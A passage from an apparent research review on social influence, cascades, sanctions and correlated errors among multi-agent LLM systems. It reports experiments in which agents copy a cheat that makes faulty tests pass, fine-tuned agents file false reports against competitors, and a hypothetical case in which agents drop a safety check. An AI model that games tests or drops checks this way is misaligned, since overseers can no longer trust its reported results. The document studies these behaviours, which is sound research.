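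Vaid suggests that the label works as permission, and notes that agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Those agents may have thought that the rule no longer applied, or only that the grader would pass the code. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, and most of the rise occurred even without labels, so the probe results add little evidence that the label works as permission.

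Some agents may not have realised that they were cheating. Adding a note that the test was faulty, without changing the method or its acceptance, cut copying from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. Perhaps some agents had taken the acceptance as a sign that the test was right after all. The honest teammate also named the faulty test in its warning, so the warning may have worked by informing agents rather than shaming them.

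Warnings did much less to prevent copying once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82 percent of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, while 20 percent copied an unlabelled one. In another experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. The agents seem to have given the system's verdict more weight than a teammate's objection.

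The evidence about sanctions is ambiguous because the audit line combined a reversal of the cheat's acceptance with news that its author had been penalised. Agents may have copied less because they no longer expected a reward, because they feared a penalty, or both. Testing the two changes in separate lines would show how much each contributed. Agents also copied less after a plain rejection that mentioned no penalty, so the lost reward probably explains at least part of the drop in copying.

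A hidden want is harder to test. Lone agents had no teammates to hide from, and 93 percent of them kept to the rule. If they wanted to cheat, something other than teammates held them back, such as the rule itself or the possibility that an overseer would read the code. Training that rewards passing tests could plausibly give a model a tendency to make tests pass, which the rule then restrains. But an agent without that tendency might also try to make tests pass if it thought its job was to get its work accepted.

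Vaid did not vary whether anyone could trace a submission to its author. An experimenter could promise some lone agents that nobody would inspect their code, without mentioning acceptance or showing them a cheat. If more of them cheated than agents given no such promise, fear of inspection must have been restraining them. For now, learning a method and learning what the system accepts together explain most of the results, and neither requires a sanction or a hidden want.

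### After the cheat is out of sight

When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if their first record had been empty. In another experiment, a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rates were 39 and 32 percent. With 168 agents in each condition, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

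Within one conversation, the model still reads the accepted cheat as part of its text. The handover removed it, so the change had mainly been in the text the agent read rather than in the agent itself. A handover might work less well if the notes described or recommended the cheat. In the large networks, where no submission had carried a label, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

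Reversing the acceptance was a weaker remedy and left 68 percent of agents cheating, far more than cheat when working alone. That resembles hysteresis, but the agents could still see a working cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

### Sanctions from regulators and from peers

Other researchers have threatened agents with penalties directly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt described enforcement as weak, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12 percent. When they read that a peer had been fined, Grok chose one 92 percent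 of the time and Gemini 80 percent.

News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect in the other direction. It was statistically significant in only two models, lowering compliance by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok. These models could in principle join a cascade of violations, in which each unpunished violation makes the next look safer. Okamoto and colleagues did not pass one agent's choice on to another, so they did not test for such a cascade.

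Threatening a fine can also reduce compliance. Gemini always obeyed the rule when it was firmly worded and mentioned no fine. It obeyed only 34 percent of the time when the prompt added an unlikely fine of $2,400, but always obeyed when the fine was large and likely. Okamoto and colleagues argue that stating a small penalty turns a prohibition into a price, and that paying it was cheaper than complying. An engineer who tried to stop a cascade with a small fine might therefore make it worse.

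A regulator, not other group members, imposed these fines. Bito and colleagues tested something closer to peer pressure by having models vote on which fruit to display. Four of the six models followed the others more often when votes carried names than when the ballot was secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to names alone but strongly to the review. In the condition d × r × m > c, names raise the chance d that others find out, and a review raises the weight r of their approval. This is the most direct evidence that reputational pressure changes what models do, although the prompt had assigned each model the preference it gave up.

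Agents that can punish one another behave less like people. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares groups with and without a stage in which players can pay to fine each other. With fines, people's contributions in the final round were about twelve tokens higher, while the agents' were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower. The agents tended to fine the players who contributed more, which gives nobody a reason to contribute, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore fines.

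Results from such games can also depend on trivial details. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that swapping the order of two listed actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without, so any difference between the groups may come from who joins them as well as from the sanctions.

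Sanctions can also spread. In a donation game described in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), agents always refused to give to a partner after one report that the partner had kept a donation. The same report about a third party had no detectable effect. In a group of eight, one scripted defector set off ten sanctions and further rounds of sanctioning, presumably because an agent that withholds a donation as punishment can look like a defector to the next agent.

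Agents may not set up such a system by themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents deliberated about rules for their own group. They often proposed penalties for the system to administer, but they never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

Agents may misuse the power to punish when someone else gives it to them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report rule violations, and any report removed its target from the game. Half of the agents ran on a model fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the game. In two of the three settings, these agents filed many false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed nearly as fast as dishonest ones. If agents risk removal whether or not they are honest, they have little reason to follow the rule. The best remedy they found scored each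 agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. It halved wrongful removals while catching as many offenders.

Little is known about what happens when such sanctions end. *PAVE* (2026) reviews earlier studies of enforcement among agents and points out that none withdrew the enforcement partway through to see whether compliance would recover. Ending a sanction and then restoring it therefore remains to be tested.

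### What agents say in public and in private

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974 that people keep unpopular opinions to themselves for fear of isolation, which makes those opinions seem even rarer. She called this the spiral of silence. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for the same pattern in 100 agents that rated a film one after another. When agents had different personas and saw the average of earlier ratings, the majority view tended to strengthen over time. When they saw the average but had no personas, their ratings stayed close to the early ones. When they had personas but didn't see the average, their ratings stayed varied.

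These agents followed a majority, but nothing shows that they silenced themselves. Every agent had to give a rating, no agent faced a sanction, and Zhong and colleagues did not ask for private opinions. An agent that treated the average rating as evidence about the film would have behaved the same way.

In the closest test so far of a preference-falsification cascade, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) asked for private opinions. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed it and 4 that they supported it. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 percent of the opponents did not voice their opposition. One agent then openly objected and asked whether it was really alone. YS counted a cascade if opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48 percent of scenarios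 with GPT-4o, but in no more than 26 percent with any other model and never with Kimi K2.7.

The opponents' prompts also included a statement that others seemed to support the policy and an instruction to try to fit in. Without either, 52 to 92 percent of opponents still did not voice opposition, and YS concludes that the conformity did not come from the prompt. But the prompt still described the agent's opinion as a private belief, which a model could reasonably read as a reason not to announce it. The private answers are also poor evidence of a want, because an agent that reported its true opinion was repeating the opinion given in its prompt.

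The rarity of cascades doesn't count strongly against the theory either. One dissenter in 20 is only 5 percent of the group, and opponents with the same instructions may all have needed to see more dissent than that. YS also tried stronger messages. When the dissenter claimed that several others privately agreed, cascades rose to 64 percent with GPT-4o and from 9 to 47 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. When it claimed that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposed, the rates were only 25 and 36 percent, respectively. Under Kuran's theory, the poll should work best, as long as people believe it. But these agents had only another participant's word for the figure, whereas in Riyadh the researchers vouched for theirs.

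A different experiment found the opposite gap between public and private answers. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Three were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. The other seven each gave a private answer after every round. They gave the false answer in private 51.6 percent of the time but endorsed it in the discussion only 19.7 percent of the time. Those that still gave the true answer in private almost never endorsed the false one in public.

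Agents that feared the adversaries' disapproval should have agreed in public and dissented in private, but these agents did the opposite. They seem to have taken the repeated claim as evidence. Much of the gap may also come from the fact that the private question required an answer, while in the discussion an agent could hedge or talk about something else. Huang and colleagues show that an observer who reads only the discussion can underestimate how far a false belief has spread, but they don't show that the agents were hiding it.

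A gap can also arise because agents misjudge one another. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) describes agents that decide correctly alone but do worse in a group, because they read ambiguous public comments as signs of a private norm that the other agents' recorded private decisions do not support. As with the Saudi men, this can happen without anyone lying.

If an agent answers the same question differently in public and in private, its answer depends on who it expects to see it. That is enough to make a group's stated consensus unreliable. The private answer isn't necessarily the sincere one, because a request for complete honesty is also a prompt, and a model may respond with what a candid person would typically say. Matching answers wouldn't prove that an agent has nothing to hide either, since it might assume that its developers read the private channel too, as they usually can.

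Researchers can try to avoid the problem by looking inside the model. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" The model has to work out "Spain" before it can answer "Madrid". Scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". In three of four models, the internal activity of agents that switched to the peers' answer still showed clear traces of the original step.

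Ni and Zou describe these traces as a represented premise and not a belief, so the traces don't show that the agent kept an opinion to itself. They appeared in all four models even when Ni and Zou removed the agent's own earlier answer, so that it answered for the first time after hearing the peers. A model can evidently work out "Spain" from the question alone while it says "Rome". The same agents also had traces of the step behind the peers' answer.

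## When the agents are copies of one model

De Marzo and colleagues' opinion groups and Hashemi and colleagues' music markets each ran on a single model. Theories of cascades describe people, who have different evidence, fear different things and give in to others at different points. Copies of one model share the same weights, which are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to text. Two copies can therefore differ only in what they read and in which words they happen to pick, since a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones.

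### What a second copy's choice is worth

In the urn game, each student draws her own ball. Suppose instead that all the students look at the same ball across a dim room. The ball matches the urn 72 percent of the time, and each student sees its colour correctly 87 percent of the time. Each student is still right two times out of three, but any two students' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The first two agree 78 percent of the time instead of 56 percent, and when they agree they are right 71 percent of the time instead of 80. A vote among a hundred students would be right about 72 percent of the time, instead of more than 99.9 percent with separate balls, because it can only establish the colour of the one ball they all saw.

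Copies of one model that receive the same input share the model's tendencies on the question, and their answers vary because each involves some randomness. An agent therefore learns little from another copy's choice that it could not have learned by answering the question again itself.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If n agents' errors all have variance σ² and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their average is

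σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent answers has variance σ²/k. The n agents are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, a hundred agents are worth 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports almost exactly this case, in which ten repeated ratings by one model were worth 1.8 independent ratings and twenty were worth 1.9.

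An agent that treats the hundred estimates as independent will be far too confident in their average. If each estimate is typically off by 10 units, the agent will expect the average to be off by about 1 unit, when the actual error is about 7.

Bara (2026) shows in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that the formula gives the exact weight of the evidence when errors follow a normal distribution. For yes-or-no reports, it is an approximation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

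### How alike the errors are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough numerical estimates and collected 2.5 million answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the same thing for models that judge other models' answers.

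| Source | Agents | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, copies of one model | 30 | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, different models | 30 | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |

The tasks differ, so the rows show only roughly how much copies and different models have in common. But the two rows from Fortuna and Bertalanič use the same questions, and on those questions even different models were worth less than two independent ones.

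Fortuna and Bertalanič also separated the copies' random errors from the error they shared. On any given question, two copies' random deviations from their model's average answer were practically uncorrelated, but both copies shared the error in that average. Combining thirty copies' answers therefore gave a more precise estimate of the model's average answer but typically reduced the error by only 1.7 percent.

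Kohli's nine models all agreed on about a third of the questions, and were wrong on 9 percent of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some questions are harder for everyone, but Kohli estimated that this explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall. Human annotators had an effective number of 5.79 on the same task.

People's forecasts also seem more independent than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5.

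In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Pairs from the same company and pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. Replacing a set of mediocre models with better ones from rival companies may therefore make the set's errors less independent.

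A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, compared with 91 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent.

Making copies' answers more varied doesn't help much either. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the teams' error changed by about 1 percent at most, because the answers still scattered around the same wrong average. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried giving each voter a different strategy for solving competition mathematics, but this didn't solve the problem. Mixing five models of similar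 accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made of copies of each model. But no mixture did better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

### Copies that have read different things

Copies with different documents or tools do have evidence to share. Bara had agents extract figures from invented documents, then combined their reports into a range of values as if the reports were independent. With one report on one document, the range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, it did so only 26 percent of the time, because the range had narrowed far more than the evidence justified. The overconfidence disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate documents to 16.

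An informational cascade among copies is therefore possible, but only if the agents' private signals come from outside the model. Ten copies that have each inspected a different part of a program have separate signals, like the students with separate balls. If all ten have read the same file, their signals are not separate, even if their reports use different words and arguments.

An agent often can't tell these cases apart from the reports alone. Bara proved that identical reports can justify different conclusions, depending on whether they share an origin. Filtering out similar-looking reports is a poor substitute for knowing their origin. One such filter was very sensitive to how the reports presented their evidence but barely responded to a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources.

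Telling agents that several reports share one origin makes only some of them less likely to believe the reports. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026, *Copies Are Not Confirmations*) gave models news reports containing false claims about invented people. One report persuaded Llama 3.2 in 6 percent of cases and phi4 in 21 percent. Three identical reprints from different outlets raised those rates to 71 and 90 percent, and a note that all three came from one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the claims without the note and none with it.

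A blanket rule to count copies once can make agents undercount independent evidence. Shao and colleagues gave such an instruction to newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Both followed it in all 744 cases where reports from one source erred independently, and their answers were further from the correct probabilities than without the instruction. The rule would also make agents discard what copies with different documents had found.

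Copies may also be especially persuasive to each other when they are wrong. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts another source's error more readily if it already found that wrong answer plausible. A copy's errors are likely to be ones the model already finds plausible.

### How models treat their own kind

For these reasons, a model should give less weight to agreement among its copies than to agreement among unrelated models. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found nearly the reverse in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They gave 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when the peers were unlabeled, 16.4 percent when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own family, and 6.9 percent when they were labeled as GPT models.

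The rise in conformity with peers from the model's own family could be due to chance, though it became statistically clear when Soffer and colleagues left out one unusually suggestible model. The fall in conformity with peers from the other family was clear with or without that model. This fall probably didn't come from a judgment about whose errors were independent, because assigning peers to a meaningless "Group Green" reduced conformity even further, to 4.2 percent. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these differences.

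Similarity can also affect what agents do when they have to guess what others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them. Six always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. In their written reasoning, they often treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar player would choose.

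Not every model reasoned this way. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when the other player was 100 percent similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity and not at all at 100 percent. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) likewise found that models changed how much they cooperated in a public goods game when they learned they were playing against themselves.

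This kind of reasoning applies to hidden preferences. A person who dislikes a rule may wrongly think she is the only one, but a copy that dislikes it, and knows that the others are copies with the same instructions, has good reason to think they dislike it too, even without a poll or a dissenter. A penalty from an overseer could still keep all the copies silent. So could the fear of being the only one to move, as in the colour game in which all ten players knew that everyone preferred green. None of these experiments tested whether copies make this inference about preferences they hide.

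### When thresholds are nearly the same

Copies with the same instructions should also have similar thresholds. Kuran's ten-person society could change because each person who joined the opposition was enough to bring in the next. As thresholds become more alike, this chain has fewer small steps. The table applies the condition S = F(S) to a large population with normally distributed thresholds. Its last two columns assume an average threshold of 40 percent.

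| Standard deviation of thresholds | Average thresholds that allow two stable states | Open dissent in the quiet state | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.355–0.645 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.21–0.79 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.12–0.88 | practically none | 39% |
| 0 | anything between 0 and 1 | none | 40% |

A group of near-copies can therefore stay silent under conditions in which a more varied group would already have spoken out. There is also less warning before the silence ends. If penalties ease gradually, open dissent rises to only 2 percent before the quiet state disappears when the standard deviation is 0.05, compared with 12 percent when it is 0.20. The change is also harder to reverse among near-copies, because the average threshold has to rise above 0.88, compared with 0.645 in the more varied group.

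If every threshold is exactly 40 percent, no agent moves until something outside the group moves 40 percent of its members at once. A software update that reaches half the agents could do this, as could a temporary influx of agents that never change their answers. If each copy instead reasons like the cooperating models and expects the rest to decide as it does, all of them might move together without waiting for one to go first.

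Similar arithmetic applies to sanctions. If copies are equally averse to pretending and care equally about approval, they all give in at the same margin. The order in which they speak then doesn't matter, unlike in the warehouse example, where it mattered whether the fiercest opponent spoke first.

In practice, copies have different instructions and have read different things, so their thresholds vary somewhat. Chance adds further variation. In the tanh rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted, an agent becomes steadily more likely to choose an opinion as support for it grows. On average, this is equivalent to drawing a new threshold at every step from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.45/β, where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The standard deviation is about 0.23 when β is 2 and 0.11 when β is 4. Copies with no lasting differences can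 therefore still change one after another, but the more strongly a model follows the majority, the closer its copies come to either all changing together or not changing at all.

### A cascade or a common response

A hundred copies may also change together because they all react to the same thing, like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Although the agents had no contact with one another, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for two different models and 14 percent for two people.

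Even when the instructions rewarded copies for differing, they matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93 percent of the time. Higher temperatures reduced the agreement. Telling the models that the other player was an identical copy made little difference on average, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from what the copies have in common rather than from reasoning about one another.

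An experimenter can tell a cascade from a common response by isolating the agents from one another. Suppose a hundred copies read a notice that a safety check is slow, and 90 of them drop the check. The experimenter then gives the same notice to another hundred copies that can't see what the others do. If about 90 of these drop the check, the notice explains the change and there was no cascade. If only 10 do, the other 80 in the connected group probably dropped it because of what they saw others do. Hiding the agents' choices from one another would prevent most of the change in the second case and none of it in the first.

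The isolated agents need the same instructions and the same number of chances to reconsider as the agents that interact. In one set of experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, agents saw their teammates' estimates and revised their own over two further rounds. The typical spread within a team shrank by 78 percent, and the teams became slightly more accurate. Other agents went through the same rounds but saw only their own previous answers. Their accuracy improved at least as much, while the spread of their answers nearly doubled. Seeing teammates' estimates therefore made the agents agree but did not make them more accurate. Without the isolated group, an observer could easily have credited the discussion with the gain in accuracy as well as the agreement.

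Isolating agents from one another doesn't stop them from coordinating if they reason about their similarity, as the models in the prisoner's dilemma did. They would look like agents responding to a common cue, and in one sense they are, because each responds to being told that the others are like it. An experimenter could test for this by withholding that information and seeing whether the agents still act alike.

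### Why the same model ends up in different places

Populations of agents running on one model can reach different outcomes, even though the copies are so alike. In the music markets, Hashemi and colleagues randomly split each model's isolated agents into two halves, and each song's share of recommendations was nearly the same in both. Once agents could see the recommendation counts, different songs became popular in parallel markets running on the same model.

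Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same probabilities, but they can still make different choices. Suppose each copy, on its own, is equally likely to recommend song A or song B. If 720 copies choose in isolation, song A's share will be between 46 and 54 percent in about 95 percent of runs, because the chance differences cancel out. If every copy after the first follows the first one's choice, the share will be 0 or 100 percent. The copies are equally alike in both cases, but in the second, one copy's random choice determines the result instead of being averaged with hundreds of others.

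The agents in the music markets also had different personas, which could have contributed to the early differences. But De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no personas, and randomness in their answers and in the order they answered was still enough to lead some groups to different outcomes from the same starting point.

Divergence between otherwise identical runs is therefore a sign that agents are influencing one another, since a common response would be much the same every time. But a cascade can also produce the same outcome in every run if the agents' reactions to one another favour one side, as those of the Llama 3.1 agents did in the naming game. Comparing runs would miss such a cascade, but isolating the agents would reveal it.
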